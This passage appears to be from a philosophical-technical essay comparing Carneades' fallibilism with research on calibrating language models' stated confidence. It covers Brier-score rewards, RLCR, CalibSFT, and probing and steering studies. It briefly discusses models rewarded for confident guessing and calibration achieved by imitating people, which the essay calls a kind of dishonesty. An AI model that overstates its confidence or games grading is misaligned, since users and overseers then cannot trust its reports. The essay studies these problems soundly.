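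The argument against the Stoics can succeed whichever interpretation is right, but anyone who uses it today has to supply the premises. The demand for infallibility and the rule against opinions both came from Zeno. Cicero saw how much the argument depended on them. He says he would hardly bother to argue with a follower of Aristotle who called an impression graspable if it came from something true, without adding that it could not have come from something false.

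## The view that confidence is a fallible guide, from Carneades to calibrated models

Carneades (214–129/8 BCE), the Academy's leader a century after Arcesilaus, argued that reason, the senses and impressions all sometimes mislead people, so nothing is an unqualified criterion of truth. The Stoics replied that a person without a criterion could not decide how to live. Carneades answered that people can live by impressions that are usually true, and can check the ones that matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* (2004) calls his theory an early instance of fallibilism, the view that a well-founded belief can still be wrong.

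Carneades wrote nothing. His pupil Clitomachus reportedly filled 400 books with his teaching, all now lost, and admitted that he had never worked out what Carneades believed. The fullest surviving account of the theory is in Sextus Empiricus's *Against the Logicians* (7.166–189), which is translated into English in a collection of texts headed *Carneades*. Cicero gives a shorter account that he took from Clitomachus.

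### Persuasive, uncontradicted and tested impressions

According to Carneades, an impression is true if it agrees with its object, and persuasive (*pithanê*) if it appears true to the person who has it. A persuasive impression can serve as a criterion if it is vivid, but not if it is faint because the object is small or far away or the person's eyesight is weak. Some vivid impressions are more persuasive than others. Carneades accepted that they are occasionally false, but thought this too rare to justify distrusting the rest, since people base their judgements and actions on what holds for the most part.

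A person can trust an impression more if it agrees with others. Someone who sees Socrates also sees his build, his ragged cloak and the place where he is standing, and if none of these seems wrong, the identification is safer. Sextus compares this to a doctor's diagnosis of fever from a high temperature together with a fast pulse, flushing and thirst. An impression that conflicts with others is harder to trust. In one version of the Troy story, Menelaus sailed home with a phantom that he took for his wife, Helen. He left it on the ship, went ashore on Pharos and met the real Helen. He saw her clearly but did not believe it was her, because he thought he had left Helen on board. This test can therefore mislead, since Menelaus rejected a true impression because it conflicted with a false belief.

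The third and most trustworthy kind of impression has also survived deliberate testing. The person checks the light, the distance, their own eyesight and whether they are awake and sane, much as an assembly examines candidates for office. Sextus's example is a man who sees a coil of rope in a dark room, takes it for a snake and jumps over it. He turns back and sees that it isn't moving, which inclines him to think it is not a snake. But snakes also go stiff in the cold, so he prods it with a stick before rejecting his first impression.

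In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, Sextus Empiricus puts testing second and the absence of conflict last. Obdrzalek (2006), in *Living in Doubt*, prefers the order given here because testing takes effort, while an impression can go uncontradicted without any.

How thoroughly people test an impression depends on the stakes and the time available. They question one witness about a small matter and several about a larger one, and in the gravest cases they check each witness against the others. A man running from his enemies who thinks he sees an ambush in a ditch turns away without stopping to look. Even a thoroughly tested impression can be false.

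Carneades's theory survives Arcesilaus's argument that false impressions can be indistinguishable from true ones, because it never required infallible impressions. It also doesn't rely on conviction alone. The man in the dark room was sure enough that he saw a snake to jump, and he needed further impressions to correct his mistake. A single confidence figure from a language model is comparable to his first glance. Asking the same model again is closer to questioning one witness repeatedly than to questioning several, since the same mistaken training data could produce the same wrong answer each time.

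### Whether "persuasive" means likely to be true

Cicero translated *pithanon* as *probabile*, and many English translations use "probable". Scholars disagree about whether Carneades meant that *pithanon* impressions are likely to be true or only that people find them convincing. Frede, Bett and Burnyeat, among others, defend the second reading. On their view, someone can follow a persuasive impression without any commitment to its truth.

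The ordinary meaning of the word supports them. The Stoics, from whom Carneades borrowed much of his terminology, also used it for claims that win assent but may be false. Zeno's example was "If someone gave birth to something, she is its mother", which sounds right, though a hen is not the mother of an egg. This reading also helps explain how an Academic could follow persuasive impressions while suspending judgement. Cicero, following Clitomachus, reports that the wise person can answer "yes" or "no" and act on how things appear, without assenting. For instance, he boards a ship for Puteoli, four miles away, with a reliable crew, a good helmsman and calm weather, because it seems probable that he will arrive, though he can't know it.

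Obdrzalek objects that this reading leaves people without a criterion. If the persuasive impression is whichever one moves a person to act, then advising people to act on what is persuasive gives them no guidance. It is also unclear why someone who doubts an impression should check the light rather than do something irrelevant, unless checking the light makes a true judgement more likely. This second objection seems decisive, because the conditions on Sextus's list affect whether people see correctly.

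She has to explain how, on her own reading, someone who takes impressions to be probably true can still suspend judgement. She suggests that Carneades withheld assent only in the sense of never treating an impression as certain. This stretches the word, as she concedes, because Cicero says that the wise person assents to nothing. Carneades may also have varied his position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sometimes argued that the wise person follows probable impressions without assent, and sometimes that the wise person assents while allowing for error.

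Neither reading gives Carneades a numerical probability. The Greeks played dice, and lenders charged more interest on riskier voyages, but there was no mathematical theory of probability. "For the most part" implies more than half the time, but nothing more exact. Carneades's tests rank impressions by trustworthiness, which makes them closer to discrimination than to calibration. The man with the stick can reasonably trust his second judgement more than his first without knowing how often either kind is right.

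### Arcesilaus and "the reasonable"

The 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* attributes a reliance on probability to Arcesilaus, but that doctrine is Carneades's. Arcesilaus's own guide was "the reasonable" (*eulogon*), which Barnes (1998), in *Arcesilaus (c.316–c.240 BC)*, describes as a criterion of sceptical action. According to Sextus, the argument for it is that happiness comes from wisdom, wisdom lies in right actions, and a right action is one that has a reasonable justification once it is done. A person who attends to the reasonable will therefore act rightly and be happy.

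Unlike Carneades's test, which applies to impressions, this one applies to actions and doesn't require one impression to be more likely true than another. The two are easy to confuse because Zeno also called a proposition reasonable if it was more apt to be true than false, such as "I will be alive tomorrow". But Sextus explains Arcesilaus's guide through the definition of right action.

Translations of the passage conflict. In the version that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the person who follows the reasonable "suspends judgment about everything", while the version in *The main primary Sources for Academic and Pyrrhonian Skepticism* has "not suspending judgment about everything". The first fits the context better, since Sextus has just concluded that the wise person suspends judgment about everything.

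### Why the Brier score favours an honest report

Numbers make it possible to reward people or models for reporting their uncertainty accurately. The Brier score does this because its expected value is best when the stated confidence p equals the true probability q that the answer is correct. The formula behind this comes from weighting the penalty for a correct answer, (1 − p)², and the penalty for an incorrect one, p², by their probabilities:

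q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if, like this one, it gives the best expected score only to the true probability.

Some rules that look sensible lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, so that 70% confidence in a correct answer received a penalty of 0.3. The expected penalty would be q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. The table compares the two rules for an answer with a 70% chance of being correct.

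| Stated confidence | Expected Brier penalty | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.2100 | 0.42 |
| 95% | 0.2725 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.3000 | 0.30 |

If forecasts are scored by the plain distance between stated confidence and outcome, a forecaster does best by claiming certainty about anything more likely than not. Squaring the distance removes that incentive because it penalizes large errors disproportionately.

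A proper scoring rule can't by itself make a report accurate. A forecaster who sincerely but wrongly puts the chance at 95% will state 95% and receive the higher penalty. But a forecaster who learns from many such penalties has a reason to improve their estimates as well as report them honestly.

### When to act on an answer

Calibrated confidence is useful because it can be set against the costs of error. Suppose that acting on a right answer gains 1 unit, acting on a wrong one loses 4, and ignoring the answer gains nothing. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected gain from acting is

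p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

This is positive only when p is above 0.8. At 90% the user gains 0.5 on average, and at 75% the user loses 0.25. More generally, if a wrong answer loses L times what a right one gains, the threshold is L / (L + 1).

The rule depends on calibration. In the earlier example of ten answers, the model gave five answers at 95% confidence, and four were correct. A user who believed the figure would expect to gain 0.75 per answer, or 3.75 in all. The user actually gains 1 four times and loses 4 once, for a total of zero. The ranking was informative, but because the model was overconfident, the user could not tell from the stated confidence that these answers would only break even.

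The same arithmetic gives a more exact version of Carneades's advice to test more when more is at stake. Suppose a check always reveals whether the answer is right, but making it means a loss of 0.3. If a wrong answer means a loss of 4, the user should skip the check only when the expected loss it prevents, 4(1 − p), is less than 0.3, which means p is above 92.5%. If a wrong answer meant a loss of 40, the threshold would be 99.25%.

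It can also be right to act on something improbable. Sextus says the man flees the ditch because he has no time to check it, but fleeing is also justified because an ambush would be much worse than a detour. If it would be 50 times as bad, he should turn away whenever the chance of an ambush is above 2%.

### Rewarding models for calibrated confidence

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common scheme gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A blind guess on a question with four options therefore scores 0.25 on average, more than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that such right-or-wrong grading rewards confident guessing. It also doesn't penalise a model for stating 99% confidence in a guess,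 because stated confidence doesn't affect the score.

Damani and colleagues changed the reward by subtracting a Brier penalty, in a method called RLCR. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give the formula:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer at 95% confidence scores −0.9025, while the same answer at 20% scores −0.04. Computing z requires a program that already has the correct answer.

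The first term is needed because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get the best possible score by giving deliberately absurd answers with 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, a model that states its true probability q of being correct scores q − q(1 − q) = q² on average. An absurd answer scores 0 and an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

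### Why training stalls on a few high numbers

A model can learn from this reward only by trying different confidence levels, and many models rarely do. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per mathematics question from three small models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 50%, and the confidence levels clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

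They show why this slows learning. Treat each confidence level as an option that the model selects with some probability. The training pressure on a level is then

(probability of stating it) × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

Suppose an answer is right 60% of the time, but the model states 95% in 98 of 100 responses and 60% in the other two. Stating 60% would lower the expected Brier penalty by 0.1225, yet the training pressure towards that figure is only about 0.0024. If the model stated each figure half the time, the pressure would be about 0.031, nearly thirteen times as strong. There is no pressure towards a figure the model never states, even if stating it would lower the penalty.

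After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B still varied its confidence too little. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test, MinervaMath, than on an easier one, Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use a wider range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target halfway between the question's success rate and its own result. If 30 of the 50 are correct, the target is 80% for the correct responses and 30% for the incorrect ones. The average target is still 60%, but the model learns to separate correct responses from incorrect ones. Since 61% of the raw targets were 0% or 100%, the researchers drew equal numbers of examples for each target value. They trained the model to reproduce the confidence targets for all responses, but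 the reasoning only for correct ones, so that it would not learn to imitate mistakes.

They then compared the methods on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight general reasoning benchmarks, which were unlike the training questions. The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
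| None beyond the released model | 59% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 64% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 65% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT alone | 59% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The right-or-wrong reward made the model more accurate at mathematics, but it barely improved calibration there and worsened calibration on general questions. Adding the Brier term more than halved the calibration error in mathematics. AUROC rose from 0.719 to 0.824 in Wang and colleagues' benchmark results, although they say that RLCR failed to improve discrimination during training. A narrow range of starting values therefore seems to limit what the model can learn from the reward, but not to prevent learning altogether.

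CalibSFT also improved calibration and discrimination when the researchers combined it with four other reinforcement learning methods. On its own, it nearly halved the calibration error on general questions but lowered AUROC, so the model's confidence became more realistic on average but no better a guide to individual answers. Even the best combination in the table had a calibration error of 0.182 on general questions, which could easily put an answer on the wrong side of an 80% threshold.

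### Training a model on its own success rate

Another approach is to sample a model repeatedly and train it to state, in one response, a confidence based on those samples. Cacioli (2026), in the preregistered study *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested this on Gemma 3 4B, a small model whose stated confidence was almost always near the maximum. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

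The planned experiment failed. Cacioli had kept only the questions on which the model's most common answer was correct, to avoid training it on false answers. This left 1,107 questions, most with a target confidence of 95%, so the model could do well in training by stating 95% every time. On new questions, its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points.

Cacioli then restored the excluded questions, which he had not planned to do, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets, shuffled among the questions, scored 0.501, so the improvement depended on pairing each question with its own confidence target. But the improvement came from one training run on one model, and accuracy still fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%.

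Cacioli describes the method as distilling self-consistency, but the targets were based on counts of correct answers, which require an answer key. If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, agreement would be perfect, but the target would be 5%. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to predict its own success from marked examples, not that agreement among its answers is enough to teach it.

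The retrained model gave almost all its answers a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Its answers at 95% were correct 77.1% of the time, and those at 5% were correct 22.3% of the time. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses four, a user who acts on the 95% answers loses about 0.15 points per answer. If a wrong answer loses only one point, the user gains about 0.54 points per answer, while acting on every answer the model gives gains almost exactly zero.

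## The view that a model's stated confidence is only text

A model can be trained to write "70%" beside answers that are right 70% of the time without being 70% confident in them. On one view, language models are never confident of anything. In *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) point out that when someone asks a model how confident it is, "the answer is more text". They argue that the model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often people are right when they express it.

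The view is plausible because of how models learn. People write "I'm absolutely certain" and "I'd say 80%" in forum posts, medical notes and detective novels, and a model trained to continue text learns which phrases tend to follow which questions. When a user asks how confident it is, the model continues the text with a figure that fits. An actor playing a surgeon says "I'm certain" because the line is in the script, and asking whether the actor's certainty is justified would be a mistake. If a model's "95%" is like the actor's line, Arcesilaus's argument has no conviction to apply to.

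Vandeventer and his co-authors are all affiliated with a company, Duo Dimensio, and their paper promotes a different kind of model, but that doesn't affect whether their argument is sound. Its weak point is the step from "the report is text" to "the report expresses nothing". A person's report of confidence is also just words, but it counts as a report because the person would have said something different if they had been less sure. The same test applies to a model, so we need to know what its stated number depends on.

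### Whether models have degrees of belief

Keeling and Street discuss the problem in terms of credences, or degrees of belief, such as being 75% sure that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. They argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. They consider it plausible but unproven that models have credences, and they argue that even if models do, current methods may not measure them.

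For the claim about meaning, they rule out two other interpretations. Researchers attribute to models confidence in claims about films and chemistry, which are not claims about tokens, so "confidence" isn't just shorthand for the probability of the next token. Many researchers also say they want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, so they want more than a useful number, because a model can't be honest about its uncertainty if the number it gives reflects nothing in the model.

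Keeling and Street interpret researchers as treating a credence as a real state that, together with what an agent wants, explains what the agent does. For example, someone who is 90% sure of rain and dislikes getting wet takes an umbrella. Such a state could exist in a computer as well as in a brain, provided it plays the same role in behavior. A model's own reports are poor evidence of credences, because a model trained to reproduce human language would produce those reports whether or not it had them. Its abilities are better evidence. A model can follow commands such as "move left" through a simulated place and then describe the layout. Degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this ability, but learned patterns of language might explain it too.

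When Keeling and Street wrote in 2024, some evidence also came from probes, small separate programs that predict something from a model's internal activity. Researchers had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones better than chance. Keeling and Street reply that this shows only that the activity contains information about truth. They argue that if a model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth, a probe could use those too. The example is far-fetched, but they are right that a system can contain information that doesn't serve as a belief.

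### Doubts about each way of measuring

Keeling and Street object to taking stated confidence as a measure of a model's credence because the model draws the number at random. If it would say "95%" in most replies and "80%" in some, a single reply can't be a direct reading of its credence. The objection is fairly mild, since, as they acknowledge, a researcher can ask many times and look at the spread.

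Agreement among repeated answers is a more awkward measure because it depends on the temperature setting, which changes each probability p to p^(1/T) before the model rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 70% and the only other answer 30% at a temperature of 1. The first answer's probability rises to 84% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 60% at 2. If the model has a credence, it presumably does not change when the user adjusts a setting. Another setting limits sampling to the most probable tokens and can make the answers almost perfectly consistent. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and no such limit. They add that nobody has explained why even these frequencies should match the model's credences.

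Measuring a model's confidence by token probabilities requires choosing which tokens to count. The probability of "Yes" alone is too narrow, because "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the claim. Even if these synonyms are counted, a formula like the one for P(True) still discards "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. There is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one credence. Rewording the question can also change the probabilities.

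These objections show that none of the methods measures a credence exactly. The readings may still be useful, since a measure can be informative before anyone can explain how it works. People's reports of confidence also vary with the wording of the question.

### Imitating a calibrated person

Good calibration would not settle whether a model has convictions. Lin and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. They said calibration is compatible with a kind of dishonesty, because such a model would not be expressing its own uncertainty.

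Suppose a chemist writes "90%" beside answers that are right 90% of the time. A model that copies both the answers and the numbers will be just as well calibrated, even though the numbers describe what the chemist knew. If the model copies the numbers but gives its own answers, and only 60% of those are right, it will be badly overconfident. Copying people's stated confidence therefore produces calibration only where the model is right about as often as they are.

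This explanation is less plausible for models trained with methods such as RLCR, which set confidence targets from the model's own successes. But such a model might have learned only to state low confidence on questions about obscure composers, without assessing its particular answer. The stated numbers alone may not show whether the model assessed its answer, so researchers have looked at how models produce them.

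### Confidence computed before anyone asks

As a model processes text, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of layers. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the difference between two lists as a direction in that space. They can also read the activations, change them, or copy them from one run to another. This requires access to the model's internals, so the experiments use openly available models, most much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

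Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether a model works out its confidence only when someone asks for it. They mainly used Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The prompt gave the model a question and its own answer, then a line break, then a request to rate its confidence. Models process text from left to right, so anything like confidence in the activations at the line break must have formed without the request.

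The researchers first used steering, which here meant adding a direction to the model's activations at a chosen token, or subtracting it. The direction was the average activations for high-confidence answers minus the average for low-confidence ones. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the confidence that the model went on to state, but steering at the next token had no effect.

The researchers ran a swap experiment to test whether the activations at the line break held information about confidence or only about the answer. They took the activations from a question on which the model was unsure and inserted them into a run on which it was confident. Its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Swapping activations between two high-confidence questions did not produce the same drop.

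They also blocked attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier ones. When the last token before the confidence rating could not draw on the line break, the first token of the rating changed in about 21% of cases. When it could not draw on the question and answer, the rating changed in about 10%, no more than in a control condition. The model therefore seems to retrieve an assessment it has already made. But blocking the line break had an effect only with a short prompt. With a longer one, the information possibly also travelled through the words in between, so the line break is probably one route among several.

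The stored assessment contains information beyond how probable the answer's words were. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues found similar signs of a stored assessment in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

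This is strong evidence against the most extreme "only text" view, that the number follows only from the conventions for answering such requests. For these models, the number depends on an earlier assessment of the particular answer. It is less clear whether that assessment is a credence. It might measure how well the answer fits the question, as Kumaran and colleagues suggest, and a false answer can fit very well.

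### How the number can miss what the activations contain

A model could have an internal state that tracks its accuracy and still state a number that depends mainly on something else. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) looked for this mismatch in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one condition the models solved problems without any mention of confidence, and in another they rated their chances of solving a problem but did not attempt it.

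The researchers trained one probe to predict how often the model got a question right over 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, on new questions, the first explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and the second up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For these two directions, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. The researchers also compared ten directions for each quantity, and the two sets were almost as far apart as random ones.

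Perpendicular directions can still carry related information. Height and weight have perpendicular axes on a graph, yet taller people tend to be heavier. The result also depends on how the researchers compute the directions. When Miao and Ungar compared average activations for high and low values instead of using probes, the similarity was +0.26 if the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 if it also solved the problem in the same response. They conclude that solving a problem interferes with judging one's chances. That may be true, but given these figures, "nearly perpendicular" describes one comparison, not models in general.

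Their attempt to correct the mismatch is more persuasive. For each question, the researchers steered the model until its stated confidence was close to a target taken from the accuracy probe. The table gives the calibration error on a set of mathematics problems, comparing the model's average stated confidence with its success rate on each question.

| Model | Calibration error before steering | Calibration error after steering |
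|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The error fell by a factor of about 3 to 11, so the activations contained usable information about accuracy that was missing from the stated numbers. The probe, which was trained on marked answers, turned those activations into an estimate of accuracy, so Miao and Ungar go too far when they describe the model as one that "knows" when it is likely to be wrong but fails to say so. Stated confidence can still track accuracy despite the mismatch. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of 0.71 when it rated answers it had already given.

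Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They studied Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on three sets of factual questions. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. When a model was confident in a wrong answer, the researchers substituted the correct answer and asked for the rating again. They selected the cases in which this lowered the model's confidence and traced which components were responsible. A small group, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the effect. Removing the strongest 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74–79% of the model's preference for high numbers over low ones.

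To test whether these components respond to the truth of an answer, the researchers tried other replacements in Qwen2.5-3B. One question was about Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had answered "architect". The shift in the table is the change in the model's internal preference for high over low numbers, averaged over all the questions tested.

| Replacement | Example | Shift in preference | Overlap in top ten components |
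|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 of 10 |
| Correct answer, other wording | political leader | −8.24 | 9 of 10 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 of 10 |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 | 7 of 10 |

The preference for high numbers fell by about the same amount whichever answer the researchers inserted, so the drop seems to have come from removing the model's own answer. These components support confidence in whatever the model said, correct or not, which is close to what a defender of the "only text" view would predict. But the researchers had deliberately selected cases in which inserting the correct answer made the model less confident. In cases where inserting it made the model more confident, they found a completely different top ten components. The result therefore describes one influence on stated confidence and leaves open whether another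 depends on the answer being correct.

Weakening the components also improved calibration. Llama-3.2-3B's calibration error fell from 0.570 to 0.020 on one set of trivia questions and from 0.171 to 0.074 on a multiple-choice test. These improvements are weaker evidence of better self-assessment than they appear, because the researchers subtracted the same direction for every question. Lowering an overconfident model's stated numbers reduces its calibration error even if the numbers are no better a guide to which answers are right. Platt scaling, a standard method that adjusts the stated numbers afterwards without changing the model, reduced the error on the trivia questions to 0.008.

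### Confidence and the decision to answer

If a credence helps to explain what an agent does, changing a model's confidence should change its behaviour. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave models hard factual questions with four options, then added a fifth option for declining to answer.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. The best predictor of whether it would abstain was the probability it had given its chosen answer earlier, before it had the option to abstain. When that probability, after recalibration, was 77%, it was about equally likely to answer or abstain. Measures of the question's difficulty and wording predicted its choice much less well.

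The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of them. Steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The model did not become more knowledgeable. As it answered more questions, its accuracy on those it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Using a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed about two thirds of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the answer options, and about a quarter to a change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence.

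The size of the effect is less surprising given how the researchers built the steering direction. They contrasted questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions on which it only barely did, so pushing the model along that direction could be expected to change how often it abstained. The experiment shows that an internal preference for answering controls whether the model answers, but it does not isolate a belief about which answer is true.

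Stated confidence also helped to predict abstention in all four models tested, including DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities. The models stated their confidence in a separate response, before they were given the option to abstain. If the stated number only followed conversational convention, it is not obvious why it would predict a later decision. However, stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

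Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions, rate their confidence and then decide whether to show the answer to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, test and prompt.

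This gap could arise even if a model's stated confidence were an honest but rough estimate of correctness. If the model abstained whenever the estimate fell below 60%, the estimate would predict every decision perfectly but correctness only roughly. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed from stated confidence whatever token probabilities could account for. If stated confidence were only a rough estimate of correctness, the remainder should have been noise. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49). The test assumes that token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about its answer. That assumption is doubtful for the four reasoning models, whose stated confidence identified correct answers better than token probability did in four of seven comparisons.

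Activations in Gemma 4 31B showed the same imbalance. A probe applied immediately after the model's answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66.

In Zeno's terms, the state behind a model's stated confidence looks more like assent than like a mark of truth. It reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer. These experiments do not address whether the model also has anything like the experience of being convinced. Arcesilaus's argument applies even without that experience, because we can ask whether the model is as ready to stand by false answers as true ones.

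### Errors that resemble knowledge

Someone who hopes to find a criterion of truth in a model could ignore its stated confidence and examine its activations directly. To satisfy Zeno, that internal signal would have to be of a kind that could not be false. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reported that information about truth is concentrated in particular tokens, and that a model can encode the correct answer while consistently giving a wrong one. But error detectors trained on one set of questions failed to generalise to others. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) only partly confirmed earlier findings of this kind, and found that the detectors worked less well on text generated by models.

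In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) say they think such failures occur because the activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned. For example, a model that has often seen "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" together may answer correctly that Obama taught law in Chicago. The same association can lead it to say, falsely, that he was born there. If it completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", it is probably guessing, since it has learned little about her.

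To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the model's access to the name in the question and measured how much its predictions changed. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Of LLaMA-3-8B's 12,293 answers, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors. Probes distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers well, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93, but reached only 0.58 to 0.69 for associated errors. The probability of the answer distinguished associated errors from correct answers at about chance, with an AUROC of 0.49.

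Some of this overlap is inevitable, because the researchers defined associated errors by their resemblance to correct answers. But the two were also similar on other measurements, such as the activations of the name itself. Training the model to decline questions also worked less well for associated errors. It learned to refuse 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, but when the researchers trained it on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions that had produced them.

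Associated errors were most common for well-known subjects. For questions about the most popular subjects, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Even if a perfect detector of guesses removed every unassociated error, about 21% of the remaining answers (14 out of 66) would be false. That is much lower than the 48% of all answers that were false, but a Stoic mark of truth could not accept any false answers.

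These errors also create a problem for the causal defence of the Stoic criterion, which holds that a cognitive impression has a different origin from a false one, even if the two seem alike. Here the origins are alike too. The model's association between Obama and Chicago comes from its training text, and it can produce both the true answer about where he taught law and the false one about where he was born.

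## Whether models are equally confident in contradictory claims

The strong form of Arcesilaus's argument requires equal conviction in a claim and its denial. This is hard to test on people, because someone who has just called a claim certain will remember doing so when asked about its denial. A language model can rate its confidence in the claim in one session and in the denial in another, with no record of the first, so researchers can test the premise on models directly.

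### What equal confidence would imply

Suppose a test set pairs each claim with its negation, such as "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" and "Fincher did not direct *Fight Club*". Exactly one claim in each pair is true. If a model gives both claims in a pair the same confidence, each true claim rated at 90% has a false counterpart also rated at 90%. The true claims and the false claims therefore have the same distribution of confidence.

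Now draw a truth and a falsehood at random, and call their confidence T and F. Because the two lists are identical, T is above F exactly as often as F is above T, so

AUROC = P(T > F) + ½ P(T = F) = ½ [P(T > F) + P(F > T) + P(T = F)] = ½

Calibration fails too, with one exception. Half of the claims at any level of confidence are true, so the model is calibrated only if it says 50% every time. If it gives both claims in a pair confidence x, their average Brier score is

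½ [(1 − x)² + x²] = ¼ + (x − ½)²

which is never better than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%.

An AUROC above 0.5 on such a set therefore refutes the strong premise for that set. An AUROC of exactly 0.5 would not prove it, because the model could give higher confidence to the true claim in half of the pairs and to the false claim in the rest.

Most researchers have tested coherence, meaning whether a model's confidence levels in a claim and its negation add up to 100%, as the rules of probability require. The strong premise is instead about the gap between the two figures.

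| Confidence in the claim | Confidence in its negation | Total | Gap | Coherent? | Equal conviction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 190% | 0 | no | yes |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 0 | yes | yes |
| 95% | 45% | 140% | 50 points | no | no |
| 95% | 5% | 100% | 90 points | yes | no |

So a model can be incoherent without supporting Arcesilaus's argument. But a high total limits the gap, because neither figure can exceed 100%. The gap can be at most 200% minus the total, so a total of 190% allows a gap of at most 10 points, while a total of 118% allows up to 82.

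### Debates in which both sides expect to win

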